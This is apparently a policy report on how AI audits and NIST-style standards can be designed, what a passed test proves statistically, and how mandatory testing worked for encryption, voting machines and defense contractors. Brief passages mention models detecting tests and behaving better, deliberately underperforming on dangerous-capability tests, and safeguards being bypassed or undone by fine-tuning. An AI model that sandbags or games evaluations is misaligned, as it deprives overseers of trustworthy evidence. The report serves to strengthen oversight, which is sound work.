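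Standards take a long time to write, and a particular benchmark may be too easy within a year. That is a good reason for standards to describe how to design and report a test instead of naming a benchmark. Rushing a standard also has a risk, since it may lock in a bad test.

### Do AI standards do any good?

In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a contractor report that NIST published in January, Lane (2026) found hardly any earlier work on whether standards achieve their goals, and even less on standards for emerging technologies, partly because people often treat publishing the standard as the goal. The report also cites an earlier NIST finding that relatively few SC 42 projects were about measurement, and that none dealt with measuring how AI systems already in use affect society.

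Lane proposes borrowing methods from the evaluation of social programs. Standards writers would first set out a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how their work should lead to the results they want. For the hiring model, the steps might be that experts agree on a test, vendors use it, vendors find and fix age gaps, and fewer older applicants lose out. Evaluators would collect data at each step to see which ones fail. If no vendor uses the test, for example, the standard may need better publicity, or the test may be bad.

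They would also estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the standard. Suppose the average age gap falls from 3.0 to 1.8 points among vendors that adopt the standard, and from 3.4 to 2.9 points among other vendors over the same period. The adopters would probably have improved by 0.5 points anyway, which leaves 0.7 of their 1.2-point improvement to credit to the standard.

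Even 0.7 could be too high, because adoption is voluntary and the vendors that adopt a fairness standard may be the ones that were already planning to fix their models. Lane notes that randomized trials would solve this problem but can be extremely expensive, while studies using existing data can be quite cheap.

The proposal is sensible but only a starting point. Nobody has yet applied it to an AI standard, and Lane's main worked example is about matching records in different databases, not auditing. Policymakers might learn more about audits from a smaller experiment. NIST could build a known age gap into a hiring model and give the model to 40 audit firms. Half would get the AI RMF alone, and the other half would also get a detailed criterion like the one above. If both groups found the gap equally often, the extra detail would add little.

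### Should the law require audits before the methods exist?

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation that included yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the audits depend on methods, definitions and qualified assessors that don't yet exist. For instance, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI). The blueprint also never defines "severe risk", although several of its main duties depend on the term.

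Khan's main worry is that Congress could override state AI laws in a day, while the new federal system might take years to build, leaving a period when neither works. Definitions alone can cause long delays. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an attack that companies must report.

The objection is strong for the risks Khan names, but it doesn't apply equally to every audit. The method for auditing the hiring model is simple and mainly lacks an agreed limit, which a regulator could set. Auditors can already check whether a frontier developer follows its own published safety policy. Khan accepts that transparency rules could start quickly because companies and states have already produced templates.

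METR's November assessment of Anthropic slightly weakens the point about self-improvement, since it shows that an outsider can make an estimate. But another assessor might have used a different method and reached a different figure, and the redactions make METR's figure hard to check.

Waiting also has a drawback, because it delays the market that Hadfield expects to pay for new methods. But creating that market before anyone can check the audits could repeat Gujarat's mistakes.

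Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. This would avoid creating a private industry from nothing, but the methods would still be missing. Khan also warns that if the government's AI center develops its tests with the companies, they may end up shaping what counts as "dangerous". Khan recommends that the public body publish its methods, have them independently checked and keep the final say over them.

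A law could instead introduce the duties in stages. Auditors could begin checking security and compliance with a company's own policies at once. For loss of control, they could at first report what they tested, what they couldn't see and how uncertain they were, without giving a pass or fail. The law would require a verdict only after the public body had published a method and different teams had got similar results with it. State laws on the same risks could stay in force until then.

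## What can a passed audit prove about an AI system?

Suppose the audit methods are settled and the hiring model passes. The vendor might then make any of three claims:

- **The vendor followed its process.** It listed age bias as a risk, tested for it before release and had a manager sign the result.
- **The model passed these tests.** On 5,000 pairs of applications, the average age gap was 1.4 points, under the permitted two.
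- **The model is safe in use.** Older people who apply to the supermarket chain get a fair chance.

As with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the first claim doesn't imply the second, because the process may allow a gap above two points. The second doesn't imply the third either. Suppose the model passes but takes 1.4 points off every older applicant's score, and the chain interviews everyone who scores at least 70. If half of the older applicants would otherwise have scored between 65 and 75, spread evenly, about 7% of all older applicants lose an interview because of their age.

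### What 3,000 clean tests show

An auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 requests for help with a crime, and the chatbot refuses them all. If *p* is the chatbot's true failure rate, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.1%. If the chatbot gets 10 million similar requests a day, the auditor can't rule out 10,000 harmful answers a day. Lowering that limit to ten a day would take about three million clean trials.

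The limit is an upper bound on the true rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate could be zero. Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make some of these effects look more common than they are.

A clean result can still be strong evidence about common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a flawed model would get through a test without a single failure:

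| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | About 0% | About 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | About 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The first column is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the second is the size of the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed. Both sets are big enough to catch a model that fails once in 100 requests. If a model fails only once in 10,000 requests, a clean result is close to worthless, because most models with that flaw would also pass.

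*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that a regulator also has to accept that some certified systems will exceed their limit. If 100 chatbots each failed 0.1% of the time, about five would get through 3,000 trials without a failure. The paper's certification method uses a more cautious formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which would give a failure-rate limit of about 2.2% for the same 3,000 clean trials. That caution could keep many acceptable models off the market, so a standard should name the formula as well as the limit.

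### Five assumptions behind the number

The 3/*n* rule depends on conditions that AI tests often don't meet. The examples below are invented.

| The rule assumes that | What might happen | Effect on the 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trials are independent | The auditor writes 120 requests and rewords each one to make 25 versions | Rises to about 0.34% if the versions tend to get similar answers |
| The auditor notices every failure | The grading software catches only half of the harmful answers | Doubles to 0.2% |
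| The auditor reports every run | The company repeats the test and reports only a clean run | A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one clean run in 20 |
| Test requests resemble real ones | Attackers send requests that the auditor never tried | No limit on failures for those requests |
| The system stays the same | The company changes a filter a week later | No limit for the new version |

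The first row uses a standard correction for related trials, which divides the number of trials, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 trials give about as much information as 880 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation.

Published results often leave out what readers need to apply the rule. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts to its Claude 2 model produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that it didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is the more useful figure because users receive responses. Similarly, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes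 an Anthropic result that counts tasks, each of which the model could attempt up to 30 times. An auditor can't treat those attempts as independent trials. A bare "0%" is even harder to interpret. It could mean no failures in 20 trials, which allows a true rate of up to 14%, or four failures in 1,000, rounded down.

The fourth assumption is probably the hardest to meet. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. This is partly by design, because attackers don't write like ordinary users. But there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can easily check whether the test prompts resemble real attacks.

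Skilled attackers also adapt each message to the last reply, so Kaur would count an expert's 100-message conversation with a chatbot as one trial. One such trial can still provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team of experts would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. An auditor could estimate the 90% figure by trying the team on a model known to have the flaw. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

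### When the test misses the point

A perfectly run test may not measure what its name suggests. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks included a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

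One of the review's examples is a set of mathematics problems from an exam that bans calculators, so the problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could score well on them and still get larger numbers wrong. The review stops in 2024, and newer benchmarks may be better. But in 2026, NIST's *New Report*, which introduced AI 800-3, found that the difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond's questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. An auditor who relied on the labels could misjudge what a high score meant.

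Testers can also fail to draw out an ability that a model has. AI researchers call the methods for bringing out a model's full abilities "elicitation". Weak elicitation is especially misleading in tests for dangerous skills, because a model passes these tests when it fails the task.

The amount of computing power that testers allow can greatly change a test's result. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, measured the length of hacking tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that models could complete 80% of the time. Leading models could complete tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) and about 14 hours with 50 million. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a longer simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

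An auditor with the smaller budget would have concluded that no model could carry out that attack. Repeating the test 3,000 times would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

The effect of a larger compute budget varies by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that larger budgets produced large gains in hacking and advanced mathematics. On a medical benchmark, scores leveled off within the usual budget. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so tests that keep an old budget may understate the abilities of new models the most. The researchers recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. This would help an auditor distinguish what a well-funded government could do with a model from what a lone criminal could do.

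The software around a model is another source of error. It controls, for example, which tools the model can use and how many steps it can take. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) warns that published scores mix what a model can do with what this software lets it do. If two auditors use different software, a difference between their scores may not reflect a difference between the models.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the model could behave the same way in all of them.

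### What lies outside the audit

An audit can be right about one system and still give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the company's best-known model, while a less restricted one inside the company poses more risk.
- The company changes the model's instructions, filters or tools after the audit.
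- Each part is safe by itself, but the parts are dangerous together, such as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window gets tools and works through a long task.
- The public service is secure, but the computers that store the model aren't. A thief who copied the model could run it without the company's safeguards.

Because of such changes, an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. The paper's remedy is a certificate that lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapses if any of them changes. The hiring model's certificate would lapse if the vendor retrained the model. It should also specify that the audit covered supermarket jobs, because the 5,000 pairs of applications reveal little about how the model would score nurses for a hospital.

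Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on how much an AI system must change before it needs a new audit, so any bill in Congress that requires reassessment would have to set a threshold. If every small update triggered an audit, companies might delay useful security fixes.

### What more access adds

In January 2024, most outside tests of private frontier models were black-box, as far as the public knew. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need to see much more:

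| Access | What the auditor can use | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Proof that particular failures exist |
| Gray-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | A more efficient search for failures |
| White-box | The model's internal workings, and the ability to retrain it | Stronger attacks, a search for hidden abilities, and clues to why failures happen |
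| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Links between failures and the company's decisions, and signs of what it didn't test |

Black-box testing has a basic limit, since nobody can try every input. White-box access provides a different kind of evidence by letting auditors examine the model's internal activity. The paper's example is a language model that might flatter users according to their politics. If an auditor can't tell from the internal activity whether a user has said they are liberal or conservative, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers on that basis. An auditor could check the hiring model for applicants' ages in the same way.

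Researchers have shown that training on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a model's safety training. An auditor who can retrain the model can therefore see what a thief or a paying customer might get it to do by retraining it.

These methods are imperfect, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't replace black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. Documents alone might describe a system that the company no longer runs.

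Auditors can also interview staff to check whether the vendor follows its written policies. A policy may say that a manager reviews every age-bias test, but an employee may admit that the manager signs them all without reading them.

More access also raises the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work in secure rooms at the company, or run their analyses remotely without being able to copy the model. METR's arrangement at Anthropic shows that access has grown since 2024, at least for a few chosen evaluators.

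### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report needs to know how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, with a sample conclusion for each. The cost figures are very uncertain guesses.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box tests and some documents | We found no evidence that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Skills that take expert elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
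| 2: moderate | Months; gray-box access, internal records and interviews | We reproduced the company's own tests, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; white-box access and constant monitoring | The company has had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
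| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. According to the paper, levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible in January 2026 but might be in 2027 with enough investment. METR's November assessment of Anthropic had some features of level 2, such as staff interviews, but addressed a narrower question.

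A level 1 audit mainly supports the claim that one system passed certain tests. A level 2 audit adds good evidence that the company followed its process in the areas the auditor sampled. Level 3 and 4 audits are meant to assess the risk from the whole company, but even a level 4 audit can't guarantee that nothing will go wrong in use.

The names of the assurance levels could easily mislead buyers. "High assurance" describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which could be that the company's safeguards are very weak. The levels also rank audits mostly by time, access and methods, rather than by how often each kind of audit has been right. A level 3 audit that used a poor test for age bias could be less informative than a good level 1 audit.

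### What limited audits can still do

Outsiders can find things that developers missed, even with imperfect methods. In one case cited by Casper and colleagues, researchers examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and sexual content, including material related to child abuse, that others had overlooked. A company could refuse to show a black-box auditor this kind of data. More recently, after Fable 5's safety evaluations, another company tested the model and found a way around its safeguards.

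Reports from users can reveal failures that are too rare for a test to catch. At 10 million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures. If only one in 1,000 led to a complaint, the company would still get ten complaints on the first day. User reports work best when people can see that something went wrong. A rejected job applicant never sees the score that a younger person would have received, so an auditor would need the employer's hiring records to check for age discrimination. When the failure is giving help with biological weapons, waiting for the first incident is unacceptable.

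Better statistics may help predict rare failures before release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even when the chance was small. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they tested more questions. They used this pattern to forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The method depends on the test questions resembling real ones.

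Repeated audits can also deter false statements. If each yearly audit has an independent 30% chance of exposing a company's false claim about its safety tests, the chance of exposure over three years is about 66%. That could be enough to keep the company honest if it would lose customers or be fined when exposed. The deterrent would be weaker if the same auditor sampled the same records every year, because an auditor who missed the false claim the first time would probably miss it again.

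Auditors can avoid many of these problems by claiming less. For the chatbot, an auditor could honestly report that one named version refused all 3,000 independent requests in the listed categories, that its failure rate on similar requests is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and that nobody tested it against skilled attackers. Few companies report results this precisely. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials.

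## How has mandatory testing against NIST standards worked in other fields?

Even a precise audit report has little effect if no company has to obtain one. US law or government contracts have made NIST documents mandatory in three fields outside AI: encryption products, voting machines and defense contractors' computer networks. In each case, a government buyer or an agency other than NIST made the rules binding, and NIST's role varied.

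| Role | Encryption products | Voting machines | Defense contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the requirements | NIST, now mostly by reference to an ISO/IEC standard | The Election Assistance Commission, with NIST's help | NIST |
| Accredit the testers | NIST | The commission, after NIST evaluates the laboratory | A private body under contract to the Pentagon |
| Test | Private laboratories | Private laboratories | The contractor itself, a private assessor or a Pentagon team |
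| Certify | NIST and its Canadian partner | The commission | The private assessor or the Pentagon team |
| Enforce | Federal agencies, as buyers | States; the commission can withdraw a certificate | The Pentagon, as buyer, and the Justice Department |

NIST checks the laboratories in the first two fields through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). NVLAP assesses a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods against ISO/IEC 17025 and extra requirements for its field. Laboratories don't have to apply, but they need accreditation to do the official tests.

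### Encryption products

Federal Information Processing Standard 140 (FIPS 140) sets requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. A federal agency that needs encryption must use a module with a FIPS 140 certificate. NIST treats data encrypted by any other module as unprotected plain text.

An Intel module for network equipment shows how long a certificate can take. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, from a project that tracks certification data, gives the dates for steps 3 to 5:

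1. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and reviews its source code. NIST's *IUT List* names many of the products at this stage, but NIST has no detailed information about them yet.
2. The laboratory sends its report to NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, as NIST's *Modules In Process* explains.
3. The laboratory pays NIST a fee, and the product waits for a free reviewer. Intel's module waited 250 days.
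4. Reviewers read the report, which took 50 days.
5. The laboratory answers the reviewers' comments, which took another 40 days. NIST and its partner needed one more day to deal with the answers.

The module reached the final stage on May 14, 2026, at least 341 days after the laboratory submitted its report. Nearly three-quarters of that time passed before anyone started the review.

The vendor picks and pays the laboratory, as the plants did in Gujarat. But a lenient laboratory can't issue the certificate itself, and government reviewers read every report before one is issued. This check is weaker than Gujarat's repeat measurements because the reviewers mostly rely on the laboratory's own test results.

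It is also the main source of delay. The wait was already about nine months in September 2020, according to *Recent and Upcoming Changes in the CMVP* (2020), a newsletter from the testing laboratory atsec. Lawlor (2025), in slides from another laboratory, put the wait at 13 to 15 months in October 2025 and listed a target of no queue by mid-2026. On August 22, 2026, NIST's list still had 196 products, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, although some were already under review.

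NIST has sometimes accepted a weaker check to save time. In 2024 it issued interim certificates after a less rigorous review, according to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*. These certificates last two years instead of the usual five.

FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2 in September 2019. NIST describes few major technical changes, and the new standard mainly refers to an international one, ISO/IEC 19790, instead of setting out the requirements itself. Yet laboratories didn't start testing against it until September 2020, and the first certificates came in December 2022, as atsec's *The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) issues the first FIPS 140-3 certificates* (2022) records. NIST had stopped accepting new products under the old standard by April 2022, so for several months vendors with new products could apply only under FIPS 140-3, although no certificates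 had yet been issued under it.

NIST set September 21, 2026, as the date for moving the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list, after which agencies could no longer choose those modules for new systems. The move did not mean the modules had become less secure. A deadline like this makes vendors update their products, but it can also lead many of them to join the validation queue at once.

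Certificates also apply only to particular versions of a product. The first four certificates under FIPS 140-3 all went to version 11.1 of an Apple encryption library, with separate ones for Intel and Apple processors. When a vendor fixes a bug, the existing certificate therefore doesn't cover the new version. NIST has shorter procedures for some updates, but until the vendor completes one, an agency may have to choose between the old certified version and a safer uncertified one.

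Certification also missed a serious weakness, known as ROCA, for at least five years. An RSA encryption key is made from two large secret prime numbers, and its public part contains their product. The key is secure as long as nobody can work out the primes from the product. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic reported that software in chips from the German company Infineon chose primes with a particular structure, which left attackers far fewer possibilities to search.

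An attacker needed only the public key, according to CERT/CC, which publishes warnings about software flaws. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* gives the researchers' estimate that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take, on average, about 50 years on one processor or a month on 600.

CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' page, says the flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012. Some were certified under FIPS 140-2, and some under Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products. The flaw lay in how the chips chose keys. Tests of whether the chips encrypted and signed correctly would probably have missed it, because the weak keys worked. Similarly, no single score from the hiring model looks wrong, and the age gap appears only across many pairs of applications.

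ROCA shows that competent testers can certify a product with a flaw that defeats its purpose. It doesn't prove that FIPS testing is useless, because one case can't show how many flaws laboratories catch before certification. ROCA was also an error in one company's product, whereas the random-number method that NIST withdrew in 2014, over suspicions that the NSA had weakened it, was in NIST's own guidance.

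### Voting machines

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency, adopts the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, which NIST helps to write. The EAC also accredits laboratories and certifies voting machines. States can choose whether to take part (EAC, *Certified Voting Systems*, 2026), but some have made the guidelines compulsory through their own laws (EAC, *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration*, 2025).

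Very few laboratories test voting machines. In the early 2020s the EAC had accredited two, SLI Compliance and Pro V&V. If one had lost its accreditation, every manufacturer would have depended on the other. Other laboratories have little reason to enter the market, because few companies make voting machines and they rarely release new ones.

Certification started slowly. The EAC's program took full effect in January 2007 but did not issue its first certificate until February 2009, for a system from MicroVote. Route Fifty's *EAC certifies first voting system under voluntary guidelines testing program* (2009) reported that the laboratory had spent 17 months testing the system against guidelines from 2005.

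Version 2.0 of the guidelines took longer to produce a certified system. The EAC adopted it on February 10, 2021, and certified the first system, Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0, on July 7, 2025 (EAC, 2025), almost four and a half years later. The dates alone don't show how much of the delay was due to testing, since the manufacturer also had to design a system that met the new requirements.

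After federal certification, the system still had to go through states' own approvals. Texas certified it in the spring of 2026 and was only the sixth state to do so, according to Hart InterCivic (2026).

Unlike NIST with FIPS 140-2, the EAC lets voting machines keep their certificates under older versions of the guidelines. This is easier on counties, which can't replace all their machines whenever the guidelines change, but it means a new version mostly affects future purchases. Whoever sets the rules has to choose between old products staying in use and a rush for new certificates.

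The EAC's strongest penalty is decertification. If a manufacturer misrepresents its product or refuses to deal with failures, the EAC can remove the system from its certified list and tell election officials and the public, according to the EAC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Whether a county must then stop using the machine depends on state law.

### Defense contractors

Since 2016 the Pentagon has required contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements from NIST Special Publication 800-171. For years it relied mostly on contractors' own statements that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The Pentagon responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification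 (CMMC), which it revised in 2024.

LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, shows how wrong a self-assessment can be. National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) says the company gave itself a perfect score of 110, while a Pentagon team that assessed it in 2024 gave it −170. The lowest possible score is −203, so the two scores were 280 points apart on a 313-point scale. This extreme case doesn't show how common such errors are, but it fits the inspector general's broader finding.

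CMMC has three levels, depending on how sensitive a company's information is:

- **Level 1:** The company assesses itself every year against 15 basic requirements.
- **Level 2:** The company must meet all 110 requirements. If it holds defense-related information, it needs an assessment by a private firm every three years. Otherwise it can assess itself.
- **Level 3:** The company must meet 24 more requirements, and a Pentagon team assesses it every three years.

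A private body, the Cyber AB, authorizes the assessment firms, and each firm must first pass a level 2 assessment by the Pentagon's team. The contractor hires the firm that decides whether to certify it, so the firm has the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. LOGZONE's case is therefore better evidence for government assessments than for private ones.

The program rule took effect in December 2024, according to the Federal Register (2025). The Pentagon planned to add the requirements to its contracts over three years, starting with self-assessments in November 2025. Private assessments were to follow a year later.

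By December 2025, 92 firms were authorized and 633 assessors were certified, for an industry of about 200,000 companies. In March 2026, 103 firms were authorized and 1,074 companies held a level 2 certificate, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by Secureframe, which sells compliance software.

If only one in ten contractors needed a private assessment every three years, the assessment firms would have to do about 6,700 a year, or 65 each. That is roughly eight times their pace since the rule took effect. They could presumably have worked faster if more contractors had already needed certificates, but the increase would still have been large.

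GAO warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not worked out how to handle a shortage of assessors. On July 13, the Pentagon suspended the requirement for private assessments, four months before it was due to begin. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, described "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to MeriTalk, a government technology site. Byte Back (2026) reported that officials also told contracting staff to remove private and Pentagon-led certification requirements from solicitations and existing contracts.

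The Department of War's official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), keeps self-assessments and some government-led assessments. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements. The country has therefore largely returned to the method that the inspector general found inadequate in 2019, though the Pentagon's own team can still check some scores.

The other reason for the suspension was cost. The Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small firm about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The agency's estimate for a self-assessment was about $388,600, according to Secureframe. On these estimates, dropping the outside assessor would save a small firm only just over a third of the cost.

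The Pentagon received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments on the program, and more than half of respondents supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That support is unsurprising, since the respondents included many of the companies that would have paid for the assessments. Davies also wanted the program to focus less on a company's security at a single point in time. In late October, a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

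Some large contractors had set their own requirements. In April 2026, L3Harris Missile Solutions asked its suppliers to prove by July 30 that they had whatever certification their contracts required. The suspension didn't require contractors to drop these demands, so a supplier might still need a certificate to keep a private customer.

**Penalties for false claims.** The main legal threat to a contractor that exaggerates its security is the False Claims Act. Under this law, the government can recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Whistleblowers can file a case themselves and receive a share of the money. Recent settlements include:

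- **Raytheon, its parent RTX, and Nightwing:** $8.4 million over alleged failures at Raytheon between 2015 and 2021, according to the Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M to Resolve False Claims*.
- **Honeywell Aerospace:** $2,042,518, as described by Wulf, Belk and Tarosky (2026), in *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gaps*. The Department of Justice's *Honeywell Settlement Agreement* (2026) shows that a whistleblower was involved and that $972,628 was restitution.
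- **Aero Turbine and its owner, Gallant:** $1.75 million, after they reported the problem themselves, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors*.
- **LOGZONE:** $507,144. The case came from the Pentagon's assessment, not from a whistleblower, as Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* points out.
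- **Swiss Automation:** a little over $400,000. A former quality-control manager who filed the case gets $65,000, according to Qui Notes' *NIST SP Standards Strike Again*.

These settlements resolve allegations without establishing that the companies broke the law, but they show that a NIST document can have expensive consequences even when NIST takes no part in enforcement.

The deterrent may still be weak for a small company. LOGZONE's settlement was less than the estimated $593,800 cost of certification. If a company that skipped the work had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of having to pay a settlement that size, its expected penalty would be only about $51,000. Legal fees and lost contracts would add to that, but an honest self-assessment could still look more expensive. More government spot checks would raise the chance of getting caught, and would probably cost less than assessing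 every company.

### Where AI differs

The government is an unusually powerful buyer in these three fields. Weapons suppliers depend on the Pentagon, and voting machine manufacturers have few customers outside government. But a supermarket chain can buy any hiring model it likes, and a federal purchasing rule would bind only vendors that also want federal customers. For the other vendors, someone would have to regulate private sales directly, or large private buyers would have to demand audits, as L3Harris did.

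AI products also change faster. If the hiring model's vendor retrained it every six months, a review as long as the Intel module's would end after the next version went on sale. The problem would be worse for frontier models, which developers replace even faster.

But some AI tests are much easier to repeat than a review of documents. A public body could run its sealed applications through each new version of the hiring model, perhaps within a day. It could update the certificate automatically if the age gap stayed within the limit, and have reviewers examine only the versions that failed or changed substantially. A month-long weapons test by experts can't be sped up in the same way.

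The shortage of auditors would also differ by type of AI. A law that suddenly required audits of every hiring tool could run into the same shortage of accredited firms as CMMC. Auditing the handful of frontier developers would require scarce experts, and accrediting more firms wouldn't help much if they all tried to hire the same few biologists.

More fundamentally, encryption has right answers, so a laboratory can give a module a known key and message and check whether the output is exactly correct. An AI evaluation usually gives only a failure rate, which varies with the test setup. Encryption testing missed the ROCA flaw even with exact answers to check against, so an AI certificate from an equally careful laboratory would deserve less confidence than an encryption certificate, at least until AI evaluation methods improve.

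AI rules would also face the problem of outdated standards. NIST published revision 3 of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but the Pentagon was still using revision 2 when it suspended private assessments more than two years later. A proposed rule for other federal contracts uses revision 3, so a company with both defense and other federal contracts might have to meet both versions. CMMC officials told GAO that updating assessors' training and exams could take up to a year after the new rules are final.

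If an AI law automatically adopted the latest version of NIST's AI RMF, a change ordered by the White House could immediately alter companies' legal duties. It would be better for the law to name one version and give a regulator a fixed period, such as six months, to adopt or reject each new one. The regulator would also need to check that enough auditors could apply the new version before the old one expired.

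A well-planned timetable only helps if audit firms trust it. Private firms trained hundreds of CMMC assessors for a requirement that the Pentagon then suspended. Firms that saw this may not hire AI auditors until a requirement is in force, which would make a shortage at the start more likely.

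## How do AI audits gain legal force in the United States today?

No federal statute requires an AI developer to get an independent audit. An audit's legal consequences currently come from state laws, one New York City law, contracts, and general laws against deception. Only Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028.

### Defenses that cite NIST

A safe harbor protects a company from liability, or gives it a defense, if it follows a named standard. Ohio has had a safe harbor law for cybersecurity since 2018. Under that law, a company sued over a data breach has a defense to some claims if its security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's.

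Texas has a similar defense for AI in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026. The act bans a short list of harmful uses, including intentional discrimination against protected groups, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Suppose the attorney general suspects that the hiring model's vendor deliberately marks down older applicants. The case would go roughly like this:

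1. The attorney general demands information about the model's purpose, training data, performance and monitoring.
2. If the evidence points to a violation, the attorney general sends the vendor a notice. The vendor has 60 days to fix the problem and confirm in writing, with evidence, that it has done so.
3. If the vendor doesn't, the attorney general can sue. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the vendor could have cured, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't.
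4. The vendor can plead in its defense that it discovered the violation itself.

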